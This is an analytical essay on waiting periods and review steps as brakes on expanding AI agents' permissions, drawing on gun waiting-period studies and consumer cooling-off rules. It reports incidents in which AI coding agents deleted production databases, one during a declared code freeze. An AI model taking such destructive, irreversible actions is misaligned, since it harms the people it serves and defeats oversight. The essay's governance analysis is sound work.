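# Designed friction and waiting periods as brakes on expanding AI system capabilities

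## What designed friction is and how a delay can lower risk

Designed friction is a delay, review step or cost that someone adds on purpose to make an action harder or slower to take. Examples include speed bumps and waiting periods for gun buyers, and companies and governments now place similar brakes on AI systems. For example, a software team might run an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks by itself. The agent can already read the company's production database, the live database customers depend on. The team also wants to give it write access so that it can correct records without waiting for an engineer. Company rules require a seven-day wait between the request and the start of access.

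Write access matters because an agent that can correct a record can also delete it. In April 2026 an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The trade site Techzine attributed much of the damage to the systems around the agent: an interface that accepted destructive commands without further checks, access keys without fine-grained limits, and backups that were deleted along with the live data. A seven-day wait would have helped PocketOS only if someone had used the week to find one of those faults.

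An expansion is any step that lets an AI system do more, such as moving from reading to writing. It can be a new tool, permission, group of users, place of operation or internal use, and the model itself need not change. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says permissions determine which actions a system is authorised to take, and recommends keeping each one to the minimum the task needs.

Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, describe frictions as changes that make an interaction more taxing. They concede that their field has no clear definition and has not settled whether a friction must be effective to count. It should not have to be, because then all friction would be effective by definition. Designed friction does have to be intentional. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation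 as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, point out that a branch that falls across a road in a storm may slow cars as well as a speed bump does, but nobody designed it. They also relay legal scholar Mark Lemley's distinction between friction that falls on everyone in order to stop a few, as at a sobriety checkpoint, and friction that only prompts reflection and leaves a considered decision alone. Friction of the second kind succeeds even if a team thinks for a week and then grants write access to a database anyway, though people worried about the database may not count that as a success.

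### The forms friction takes

The seven-day rule is a fixed wait, which ends after a set time. A wait can also end when a condition is met, for instance once the agent has made 500 edits to a copy of the database without a bad one. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), on delayed access to generative AI, lists the usual end points as elapsed time, the completion of a stage or a prescribed action by the user. A fixed wait is easy to enforce but can expire before anyone has learned anything. A conditional wait avoids that, but its length is uncertain and someone must decide who certifies that the agent has met the condition.

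In a review step, a person or committee examines the request before it goes ahead. How long the review takes depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the workload exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

An approval prompt covers only a single action, which a person must allow before the agent carries it out. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another lets low-risk ones through, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on whether the action is reversible and how much damage it could do. The seven-day wait applies to a standing permission, which is a lasting right to use a tool or resource without asking each time,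 so one decision may cover thousands of later edits.

Friction can also be a plain cost, such as a fee or a long written justification, with no waiting in it.

Any brake has to restrict the system's access directly. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database during a declared "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025). The freeze had evidently left the agent able to write to the database.

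### When the time runs out

One easily overlooked detail of the seven-day rule is what happens if nobody acts before the time runs out. Public licensing offices have chosen different defaults. Under Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Time Limitation*, a complete licence application is in effect granted if the agency has not finished with it after 60 days. In southern California, South Coast AQMD's *Rule 215. Permits Deemed Denied* (1976) keeps the project blocked after a missed deadline but lets an applicant for an air-quality permit treat the delay as a refusal and appeal. An English local authority does not let food premises gain approval by default. North Tyneside Council's *Will tacit consent apply?* explains that the public interest requires officials to process the application first.

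If database access turns on automatically on day eight, any request that an overworked reviewer hasn't opened is approved by default. Keeping access off until the reviewer approves it prevents this, but unopened requests then stay blocked, including good ones, and the teams that made them have a reason to look for another way in.

Delays also differ in whether they come before or after the action. A waiting period must pass before a purchase, permission or deployment takes effect. A cancellation period begins once the deal exists and lets someone undo it. French law has both, and the government guide Service-Public.fr describes them together in *Reflection and withdrawal periods*. A patient who wants cosmetic surgery must wait at least 15 days after receiving the quote before committing, and cannot shorten this period even by asking. A borrower who accepts consumer credit has 14 days afterwards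 to back out. Both kinds are called "cooling-off periods" when the aim is to let someone reconsider, which causes confusion. Mankowski (2012), in *Right of Withdrawal*, uses the phrase for a pause after the transaction. A Thomson Reuters glossary entry (2015) uses it for a period before the contract binds, after which the contract takes effect unless the customer objects.

Mankowski notes that a cancellation period after signing lets the buyer discover facts that nobody could have known beforehand. Similarly, a team that gives an agent a week's provisional access can inspect the edits it actually makes. But cancelling a permission does not restore deleted records, so a cancellation period suits expansions whose worst results a team can reverse. That excludes write access to a database without isolated backups.

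### Five ways a delay could lower risk

A week's wait might make the database safer in at least five ways, but each depends on a condition that the wait itself does not supply.

A waiting period can lower risk because the person requesting a new capability may stop wanting it. For example, an engineer might request access on a Friday evening so that an agent can repair a failed data transfer, but by the next Friday the problem is fixed and the engineer no longer wants the access. This is the main idea behind delays on gun purchases. It works only if the wish fades before the wait ends, and a company that plans to sell an agent for editing customer records will want write access as much on day eight as on day one. It also depends on what happens when the wait ends. If the access switches on automatically, the engineer's change of mind has no effect unless the engineer remembers to cancel.

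During a delay, new information may arrive if someone is looking for it. Economists disagree about how much can be learned this way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can learn about a technology's risks over time, and find that the best adoption path is gradual. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that regulators learn through real-world use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption because the harms then surface sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

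The two results concern different kinds of ignorance, and the database case involves both. A team can run the agent on a copy to find out whether it garbles dates, but how it handles real customers' strange requests may only show in live use. Gans's argument seems weakest where the first lesson could mean losing the whole database. A limited trial is a middle course. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), written from a venture capital firm about companies deciding when to adopt AI, distinguishes such a trial sharply from waiting, which keeps the option open but builds no knowledge inside the company. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds the pilot's cost. Seven days of running the agent on a copy is therefore a different brake from seven days in a queue, though the rule book might describe them identically.

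Friction may also lead teams to drop weak requests. If a request has value *b* to a team and the friction imposes a burden *c*, the team persists when *b* > *c*. A burden that is the same for every request removes the ones their teams value least, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. A reckless team with a bonus at stake will persist, while a careful team with a modest use gives up. Friction reliably lowers risk only if it burdens dangerous requests more, as a speed bump jolts faster drivers harder. For the database, the company could require the team to prove that it can restore everything from a backup. This takes an hour for a team with working backups but may take the whole week for a team without them.

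Even well-aimed friction slows some people it wasn't meant to slow. Frischmann and Benesch quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie on the ambulance that has to slow down for a speed bump. Friction that keeps people from something they want or are entitled to is called sludge. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), on whether to release AI models that anyone can download, therefore recommends separate estimates of how much withholding a model deters casual misusers and how much it burdens legitimate users.

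A delay gives other people time to object, but they need to hear of the request and have the power to stop it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a person who can only warn, audit or recommend does not have control. They observe that at today's AI companies, different parties hold the abilities to build and check and the authority to stop, and independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot halt anything. In the database case, the objector is probably the administrator who would have to rebuild the tables. The administrator cannot stop the request during the week's delay if it goes to a mailbox they never read, or if they can only comment on it.

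Finally, many delays together may slow the growth of what AI systems can do, which leaves more time for safeguards to catch up. This requires the delays to add up, and often they do not. A team that files ten requests on the same day gets all ten a week late, then continues at its old pace. A team that files while it is still building may lose no time. Delays do add up when each expansion depends on the one before. If every step takes 21 days of work plus a seven-day wait that cannot overlap with it, the wait lowers the pace by a quarter. If AI tools then cut the work to a single day, the same wait lowers the pace by seven-eighths. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about superintelligent agents, which it says are so efficient that they have little idle time to absorb mandatory authorisation delays.

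How much slower growth helps depends on how quickly people can respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the worrying case as τ<sub>capability</sub> < τ<sub>response</sub>, meaning that the time between consequential changes to a system is shorter than the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate safeguard in place. A waiting period lengthens the time between changes without shortening the time people need to respond. The inequality alone does not show that safeguards fail, since existing restrictions may already cover the change.

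### Where a delayed request ends up

Suppose the team's request does not go through in its original form at the end of the week. The team may have abandoned the request, or improved it by asking for write access to one table instead of forty. The request may only be delayed, because the team files it again and gets it. Or the friction may have displaced the request to another path, as when an engineer gives the agent a colleague's password. Reaching the same expansion by a path that the friction does not cover is called routing around. Frischmann and Benesch note that the delay and discomfort of speed bumps can likewise lead drivers to consider other routes, which shifts the burden to the neighbours.

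A company that only counts blocked requests cannot tell whether they led to a safer result, such as a narrower permission, or a riskier one, such as a borrowed password. Suppose a company receives 100 requests a year, and each carries an expected loss of $10,000 in damaged data if granted at once, or $1 million in total. After the company introduces a waiting period, 70 requests go through unchanged and 30 are logged as blocked. Suppose also that a narrower permission carries an expected loss of $1,000, and a borrowed password, which leaves no proper record of who did what, carries one of $30,000.

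| What became of the 30 blocked requests | Expected yearly loss from all 100 |
|---|---|
| Abandoned | $700,000 |
| Improved | $730,000 |
| Merely later | about $1,000,000 |
| Displaced | $1,600,000 |

The log is the same in every row. The table leaves out the direct effect of the week-long wait, which removes about 2 per cent of a year's exposure. On these invented figures, the wait has no net benefit if ten of the 30 teams borrow a password and the other 20 give up, and it does net harm if an eleventh team borrows one.

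A count of blocked requests can also understate the effect of a waiting period, since it omits teams that never file a request because they know about the wait. Frischmann and Benesch suggest that sobriety checkpoints may do more by deterring drunk drivers than by catching them, provided the public knows about the checkpoints, so a checkpoint with few arrests may be working well. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise warn against treating the number of stops as a score, and prefer to measure how many decisions changed after a challenge.

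The wait lowers risk only if it reduces total harm across every path by which an agent could have reached the database. The total must include the damage done through borrowed passwords and the harm from customer records that stayed wrong for a week because a sound request was waiting in the queue.

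## Waiting periods for buying a gun

For more than half a century, American states have imposed and repealed waiting periods for gun buyers at different times, so researchers can compare deaths in states that changed their laws with deaths in states that did not. This is a better test than most other kinds of designed friction have had.

To buy a gun from a licensed dealer, a buyer fills in an application. The dealer submits it by phone or computer to the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which normally returns a result within minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. In states with a waiting period, the buyer must wait until it ends to collect the gun. In January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for all guns and four more had them for certain types, with waits of three to 14 days,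 according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. Other states require a permit, and the time officials take to process it acts as a waiting period. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues report in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* that the legal limit on processing time ranges from three days in Nebraska to six months in New York.

The buyer's second trip to the shop is an important part of the design because a buyer who has changed their mind only has to stay at home. An engineer whose access switches on automatically after the wait has to remember to cancel it.

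### An impulse that fades

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) observe that anger and suicidal impulses are powerful but usually pass. They cite a study in which domestic violence rose by 10 per cent after the local football team lost a game it had been expected to win. A buyer who receives the gun several days after becoming angry may no longer want to use it, or may have lost the opportunity.

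The theory is more direct for suicide. Edwards and colleagues cite a study of people who survived nearly lethal attempts, in which 70 per cent had deliberated for less than an hour. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so a delay that gets someone through the crisis often prevents their suicide altogether.

A wait can interrupt a suicide in this way only if the person uses a newly bought gun, and few do. In a study of sites in Tennessee and Washington that Edwards and colleagues cite, about 5 per cent of people who killed themselves with a gun had obtained it within the previous two weeks. In a smaller New Hampshire study, at least 8 per cent of the guns had been bought or rented within a week of the death. These figures suggest that cooling off could prevent roughly 5 to 8 per cent of gun suicides at most. A much larger fall would need another explanation, such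 as the inconvenience putting some people off owning a gun at all.

### The estimate of 17 per cent fewer gun homicides

Luca and colleagues collected every change in state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014 and matched them with yearly counts of gun deaths. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a handgun waiting period at some point in those years.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time instead of levels. Comparing levels between states with and without waits would mislead, because those states also differ in gun ownership, poverty and much else. Suppose a state adopts a wait and its gun homicide rate falls from 6.0 to 4.8 per 100,000 people, a drop of 1.2. Over the same years, the rate in states that changed nothing falls from 5.0 to 4.5, a drop of 0.5. The estimated effect of the wait is the difference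 between the two drops, 0.7 per 100,000. This estimate relies on the assumption that without the law, the first state's rate would also have fallen by 0.5.

With many states and years, the same comparison becomes an equation:

ln(*r*<sub>st</sub>) = α<sub>s</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + β*W*<sub>st</sub> + γ*B*<sub>st</sub> + δ*X*<sub>st</sub> + ε<sub>st</sub>

Here *r* is the death rate in state *s* and year *t*, α accounts for permanent differences between states, and λ accounts for changes that affected all states in a given year. *W* is 1 if the state had a waiting period, *B* is 1 if it required background checks for dealers' sales, *X* holds other conditions such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, β, was −0.186 for gun homicides, a fall of about 17 per cent (e<sup>−0.186</sup> is about 0.83), or 36 fewer gun homicides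 a year in an average state. The standard error of 0.071 gives a wide margin, from about 5 to 28 per cent.

Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so there was no sign that killers were switching weapons. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 per cent, depending on the control variables.

This kind of estimate is biased if gun homicides were already following a different trend in the states that adopted waiting periods, so Luca and colleagues also ran a version that gave each state its own long-term trend. With the full set of controls, the estimated fall in gun homicides shrank to about 12 per cent but remained statistically significant. They also found that gun homicides were already about 4 per cent lower two years before adoption and 7 per cent lower one year before, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the first year after adoption, gun homicides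 were 16 per cent lower.

Other things may also have changed when the laws did. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for policing tactics, drug use or exposure to lead, which may have changed differently from state to state. Legislators may also adopt waiting periods in response to violence. Edwards and colleagues tested whether past death rates predicted adoption. Homicide rates did in 12 of 27 versions of the test, and suicide rates did in two of 27. States with more homicides were less likely to adopt a waiting period, contrary to the usual concern, but the link still makes the homicide comparison less reliable than the suicide one.

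### The Brady Act as a second test

The federal Brady Act let researchers study waiting periods that states had not chosen themselves. From February 1994 to November 1998, the law required a background check on anyone buying a handgun from a licensed dealer, and a five-day wait to give local police time to carry it out. Nineteen states acquired a new waiting period. The others already had one or ran checks fast enough not to need one. Cooling off was largely a by-product of the time allowed for checks, and many states dropped their waits once the FBI's instant check system replaced the federal waiting period.

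Using only data from 1990 to 1998, Luca and colleagues again found about 17 per cent fewer gun homicides, along with 6 per cent fewer gun suicides. Many states got background checks and waiting periods at the same time, which weakens the finding. The researchers could separate the two effects only because some states had checks without a new waiting period. When they left background checks out of the model, the fall in gun homicides was about 10 per cent and not statistically significant.

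Ludwig and Cook studied the same law in 2000 and found much less. According to Edwards and colleagues, they compared deaths from 1985 to 1997 and found only one significant effect, a fall in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over. Luca and colleagues reply that Ludwig and Cook misclassified many of the states, and they code 16 differently. Ludwig and Cook counted South Dakota, for instance, as newly affected, although it had required a two-day wait since at least 1935. The correction is fair, since researchers cannot measure the effect of a new wait in a state that already had one, but it also means that the Brady result depends heavily on how they classify a modest number of states.

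### The dispute over homicide

Edwards and colleagues examined the years 1990 to 2013 and found that waiting periods had no statistically significant effect on homicides. They also found no significant effect when they looked only at killings by spouses and partners, where sudden anger should matter most.

Their explanation is that most criminals do not buy guns from dealers. They cite research in which about 80 per cent of offenders had obtained guns through secondary or illegal markets. If the same holds for people who commit gun homicides, a waiting period for dealer sales would affect only about a fifth of cases, and it would have to prevent about 85 per cent of those to lower the total by 17 per cent. That seems too much to expect from a few days' delay. However, killers may differ from other offenders, and a wait might also reduce the supply of guns that later reach the secondary market.

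Luca and colleagues also count permit systems as waiting periods, though permits screen buyers as well as delay purchases. They report that the effect isn't limited to states with permits, but screening may still account for some of the 17 per cent.

In January 2026, the research organisation RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review that draws on 207 studies. According to Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. "Moderate" is the second-highest grade on RAND's scale. It is odd that the evidence is stronger for total homicides than for gun homicides, because the effect of a wait for guns should be clearest in gun homicides. The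 grades rate the strength of the evidence for each outcome, and neither homicide grade confirms the figure of 17 per cent.

### Fewer gun suicides, and the question of other methods

The studies agree more on suicide, though their estimates vary widely. Arnold and Priestley (2025), summarised in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, also considered how far each county is from a state without a waiting period. In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) used county death records from 1959 to 2019 to study both the adoption and the repeal of waiting periods.

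| Study | Change in gun suicides | Change in other suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, with controls | −7% | none that is significant |
| Luca and colleagues, with controls and state trends | −1%, not significant | +5%, borderline |
| Edwards and colleagues | about −3% | none that is significant |
| Arnold and Priestley | about −5% | not separate; all suicides −2% |
| Hadah and colleagues, adoption of a wait | −12% | no rise |
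| Hadah and colleagues, repeal of a wait | +4.5% | +12.6% |

The second row is awkward for supporters of waiting periods. When the model allows each state its own trend, the fall in gun suicides nearly disappears, and the point estimates suggest that people used other methods. But Edwards and colleagues also allowed for state trends and still found a fall, with no sign of switching. Arnold and Priestley's figures fit theirs reasonably well. Guns account for about half of American suicides, so a 5 per cent fall with no switching should lower the total by about 2.5 per cent, close to the 2 per cent they report.

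The 12 per cent figure from Hadah and colleagues needs more caution. It is above the ceiling suggested by the share of newly bought guns. The paper also reports that gun suicides fell by 14.4 per 100,000 among white people but by only 0.92 per 100,000 in the whole population. These numbers are hard to reconcile, since white people make up most of the population. An earlier draft by two of the three researchers, Compta and Hadah (2025), put the overall fall at 0.5 per 100,000, which was not statistically significant. After states repealed their waiting periods, suicides by other methods rose more than gun suicides. Making guns easier to buy gives nobody a reason to use another method, so something else was probably changing in those states. A reduction of 3 to 5 per cent seems the safest reading of the evidence as a whole.

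Psychiatric News reported that a study by Goh and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, linked waiting periods, handgun permits and concealed-carry licences to fewer gun suicides. Hadah and colleagues cite Oliphant (2022), who found that suicides increased after Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour waiting period. Edwards and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of waiting periods lasted for a while after repeal, perhaps because buyers and sellers did not know the law had changed.

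Researchers also disagree about how long the wait should be. Edwards and colleagues found no additional benefit from waits of a week or more, which makes sense if most suicidal crises last less than a day, but Hadah and colleagues found that each extra day helped. If Edwards and colleagues are right, a state that lengthens its wait from two days to 14 burdens buyers more but saves few additional lives.

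Waiting periods would still save lives if some people switched to another method, because guns are unusually lethal. About 90 per cent of suicide attempts with a gun end in death, compared with about 53 per cent for hanging, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. At those rates, if a wait led 100 people to attempt suicide by hanging instead of with a gun, about 37 more of them would survive.

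### Guns that the wait does not cover

A person who already has a gun at home can use it while waiting for another. Edwards and colleagues found some evidence that this matters when they sorted states by background checks per person, a rough measure of how many guns people buy. Waiting periods reduced gun suicides in the half of states with the fewest checks. The researchers could not detect an effect in the other half, perhaps because people there can more easily get a gun from family, friends or neighbours. They warn that each group contains few changes in the law.

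Buyers can also avoid a waiting period by driving to a state without one. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from such a state. These trips can distort the research, because the effect of one state's law then depends partly on its neighbour's.

Private sales are a third route. Federal law does not regulate gun transfers between private individuals, though 21 states and the District of Columbia require background checks for most private handgun sales. A waiting period that applies only to licensed dealers does not delay a purchase from a neighbour.

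### When the background check runs late

The federal background check has its own time limit, separate from any state's waiting period. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the sale proceeds by default. This protects buyers by preventing the FBI from blocking a purchase by never answering. But the checks that take longest may be the ones in which an examiner is still looking for a missing court record, and those sales go through without a decision.

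If the record shows after the handover that the buyer cannot legally own a gun, officials must recover the weapon from the buyer's home, and the buyer may already have used it. Refusing the sale before the handover avoids the need for recovery. Releasing a gun too early is therefore a worse mistake than making a lawful buyer wait some days, because it can lead to a death.

A week-long state waiting period partly makes up for the federal default by giving a slow background check a few more days to finish before the buyer can collect the gun. The wait gives the buyer time to reconsider, and the extra days can help the examiner even if the buyer's intentions do not change.

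### Buyers who need a gun quickly

The wait also applies to people with good reasons to hurry. Someone whose former partner has just threatened to kill them may want a gun that evening, and a seven-day wait leaves them without one during what may be the most dangerous week. The rule delays this buyer even though their urgency is a reason to act sooner.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens. Napoletano notes that RAND's review found major gaps in research on defensive gun use. Homicide studies count victims who died while waiting for a gun, but they cannot separate those deaths from the deaths the wait prevented. They also do not measure the fear and expense of people who were not physically harmed.

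American courts disagree about whether this burden is constitutional. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit found New Mexico's seven-day wait likely unconstitutional. *Waiting Periods Ruled Unconstitutional* (Huffman, 2026) quotes the court's holding that such waits prevent "the lawful acquisition of firearms" and fit no historical exception to the right to bear arms. New Mexico did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and in November 2026 it agreed to stop enforcing the law, according to *New Mexico Agrees to Halt Enforcement of Firearms Purchase Waiting Period* (2026), published by the gun-rights group JPFO.

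The First Circuit took the opposite view of Maine's 72-hour wait, holding that it is a condition on the sale of guns and does not implicate the Second Amendment. The gun-rights journalist Cam Edwards (2026), in *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law*, objects that this reasoning would let a state make buyers wait weeks or months. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the wait in force while the lawsuit continues in the district court.

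Colorado was defending its three-day wait in court in August 2026, as Knighton (2026) reported in *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court*. Florida conceded that its wait was unconstitutional, but a federal judge refused to end it, according to Charles (2026) in *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment*. The appeals courts are split over what the Second Amendment covers, and that dispute does not settle whether waits save lives.

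### What an AI expansion would have to resemble

The gun evidence supports a waiting period for expanding an AI system's capabilities only if the desire to expand them is temporary. An engineer dealing with an outage may want to give an agent write access to every table in the database, but find the idea reckless once the outage is over. A company's commercial plans last longer because competition gives it a continuing reason to go ahead.

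A gun buyer usually decides alone, so the purchase ends if that person changes their mind. In a company, a manager and a customer may also want the access an engineer has requested for an AI system. If the engineer reconsiders during the week-long wait, the request can still go ahead, and a colleague can take up the permission when the wait ends.

For a waiting period to work, the engineer must also lack a ready substitute. Someone who already has an administrator's password can avoid the wait, much as a buyer who already owns a gun can. Most other methods available to a suicidal person who cannot get a gun are less lethal, but an engineer who cannot get permission may turn to something riskier, such as a borrowed password.

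The outage at two in the morning fits the evidence best, but even there a waiting period poses the same problem as it does for a gun buyer under threat. The engineer's wish for access is likely to pass, but the access may also be most useful in those few hours. A fixed wait delays sound requests as well as reckless ones. A company could instead let a second engineer, not working on the outage, approve access to a single table, with that access expiring automatically in the morning.

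## Cooling-off periods for consumers

Most consumer cooling-off periods give buyers time to cancel a deal they have already made, and the deal stands if they do nothing. In the United States, someone who signs a contract with a door-to-door seller usually has three days to cancel it, and in the European Union most people who buy online or on the doorstep have 14 days to withdraw. By contrast, a gun buyer who has second thoughts during a waiting period can drop the purchase by staying at home.

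A few rules require a wait before the sale instead of after it. Since 2015, for example, British car dealers have had to wait before completing the sale of one kind of insurance. A customer who does nothing during or after the wait does not get the insurance.

Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, recounts that a US congressman proposed in 1968 that lenders who take a claim on a borrower's home disclose the terms three days before the deal. The House of Representatives adopted the idea without debate. Negotiators from the two chambers then replaced this waiting period with a right to cancel within three business days after the deal, without giving a reason in their report.

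### How few buyers cancel

Legislators created these rights to protect people from high-pressure selling. They expected buyers to recover from the sales talk within a few days and back out. Sovern, a law professor, tested this in 2010 by having research assistants telephone 1,875 American businesses. Representatives of 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of them said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Most were home improvement contractors and the rest were gyms.

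Of the sellers who gave notice, 35 per cent said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 per cent said that fewer than one buyer in 100 did. Only 3 per cent reported that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled.

Sellers who told buyers about the right to cancel, as well as giving them the written notice, were more likely to report cancellations. Among those who relied on the notice alone, 53 per cent said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller admitted to not mentioning it because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

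The difference is statistically significant, but nobody assigned sellers at random to speak or stay silent, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The percentages are also of sellers, not buyers. If one buyer in 100 cancels, a contractor who has signed 20 contracts has probably never seen a cancellation, while one who has signed 2,000 almost certainly has. Sovern adds that the tenth of businesses that answered may be more conscientious than the rest, and that some may have misremembered. The survey included no pure door-to-door sellers, because few remain.

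Older studies point the same way, though. In 1981 the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored a survey of more than 1,400 consumers. Many had recently bought something at home, at work or at a sales party, and none reported using the right to cancel. In a companion survey, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that 0.3 per cent of contracts were cancelled within three days, although about a third of the executives did not know the number or left cancellations to their distributors.

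More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. This should reassure anyone who feared the rule would ruin honest businesses, but low costs are to be expected when buyers hardly ever use the right.

### Why buyers stay in the deal

Ignorance of the right to cancel explains only part of this. In the 1981 consumer survey, 80 per cent of buyers said they had learned of the right before agreeing to buy. Psychologists offer several other reasons.

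People value a thing more once they regard it as theirs, which psychologists call the endowment effect. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers handed out mugs to some people and chocolate bars to others, then offered a swap. About nine in ten people in each group kept what they had. In another experiment, even restaurant coupons produced a similar effect, so signing a contract might be enough to make a buyer feel that a new kitchen is already theirs.

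Inertia also makes buyers less likely to cancel, because cancelling takes effort. Buyers want to be consistent with their earlier choice, too. People who had just predicted that a horse would win a race then rated that horse more highly, and a homeowner who has chosen a contractor may likewise discount reasons to think the choice was wrong.

Paul Harrison, a marketing researcher at Deakin University in Australia, and his colleague Josh Newton conducted an online survey that presented 759 consumers with cancellation periods and with an alternative that required them to opt in. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people offered a cancellation period did not change their minds, even when they had a subjectively better alternative. He argues that admitting a mistake takes mental effort, especially after someone has worked at a decision. His earlier research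 on sales in the home found that people who had signed expensive contracts for poor educational software were very unlikely to cancel within the ten days allowed. That research usefully complements the survey because it examined real contracts rather than responses to a questionnaire.

A right to cancel might lead people to accept deals they would otherwise refuse. Sovern cites researchers who found that buyers overestimate how likely they are to back out later. When he asked sellers whether the right made customers more willing to buy, 31 per cent of those who answered thought it did and 58 per cent thought it did not.

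Sellers often hold back goods until the cancellation period ends, so buyers cannot inspect them while they can still cancel. In the 1981 survey, 82 per cent of buyers received their purchase only after the three days were over, so they had little new information to help them reconsider.

### Making the buyer confirm

Harrison proposes reversing the default, so that a contract signed at home lapses unless the consumer contacts the company between 24 and 48 hours later to confirm it. The seller may not contact the consumer during that time. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, made a similar proposal in 1970.

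Inertia affects this design as well. About 30 per cent of the people in Harrison's research responded only after the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. Some of them presumably wanted the product and might have missed the deal if a rule had barred the seller from contacting them.

Each default therefore produces its own kind of mistake. Suppose a share *r* of buyers regret a deal, a share *a* of those cancel when they can, and a share *b* of the contented buyers confirm when they must. Suppose also that nobody confirms a deal they regret. If an unwanted deal costs a buyer *L* and a lost good deal costs *G*, requiring confirmation is better when

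*r*(1 − *a*)*L* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)*G*

For example, suppose 20 of 100 buyers regret an purchase, using invented figures. If the sale stands unless the buyer cancels, and only two of the 20 cancel, 18 are stuck with something they do not want. If the sale lapses unless the buyer confirms, and 64 of the 80 contented buyers confirm, 16 lose a deal they wanted. The two designs lead to almost the same number of mistakes here, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse.

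### Could few cancellations be a sign of success?

If sellers know that buyers can cancel, they may stop bullying them, and few buyers will then want to cancel. Fred McChesney raised this possibility in 1984, though he thought it equally possible that doorstep selling had never been a serious problem. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, Sovern also said that low cancellation numbers could mean either that buyers get better deals or that cooling-off periods have no effect.

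In his article, Sovern is more sceptical, doubting that cancellations are common enough to deter an unscrupulous merchant. But cancellations would also be rare if sellers had already improved, much as a well-known sobriety checkpoint may catch few drunk drivers. Deterrence depends on how many buyers would cancel if a seller used high-pressure tactics, which cannot be inferred from the present rate among better-behaved sellers.

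Several state officials told the Federal Trade Commission that complaints fell sharply after their states adopted cancellation rights, but other evidence counts against the optimistic reading. In Michigan, which already had such a law, a consumer official reported 68 complaints about doorstep sales, and the buyer had asked the seller to cancel within three business days in only seven of those cases. The other buyers were unhappy but let the deadline pass. The gap between written and spoken notice also counts against the optimistic reading, because telling contented buyers that they can cancel should make little difference.

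The law may also have changed little because many sellers already accepted cancellations. About 90 per cent of the dealers who answered a Connecticut survey in 1969 said they had done so before the state's law took effect.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure regret as well as cancellations. They could ask buyers some weeks after a purchase whether the seller had pressed them and whether they wished they had backed out. They would do this before and after the right was introduced, in states that adopted it and states that did not. If the right improves sellers' behaviour, regret should fall in the adopting states even though few buyers cancel. If it does nothing, regret should not change. A cheaper test would be to tell a random half of buyers about the right aloud. If the extra cancellations in that half came mainly from people who had been pressed into buying, the other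 half would contain many others stuck with the same bad deal.

### A two-day wait for car insurance add-ons

After a theft or a bad crash, an ordinary motor insurer pays what the car was worth on the day, which may be much less than the owner paid for it or still owes on it. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the difference. In Britain, dealers sold most GAP insurance as an add-on, to customers who were focused on buying the car.

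The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, found in 2014 that insurers paid out only £10 in claims for every £100 that customers spent on add-on insurance. Of those customers, 59 per cent had not thought of buying the insurance until the day they bought it. Before the FCA had settled on a remedy, Motor Finance Online quoted an industry executive who said that many dealers were already offering a 30-day "cooling off" period, during which customers could back out.

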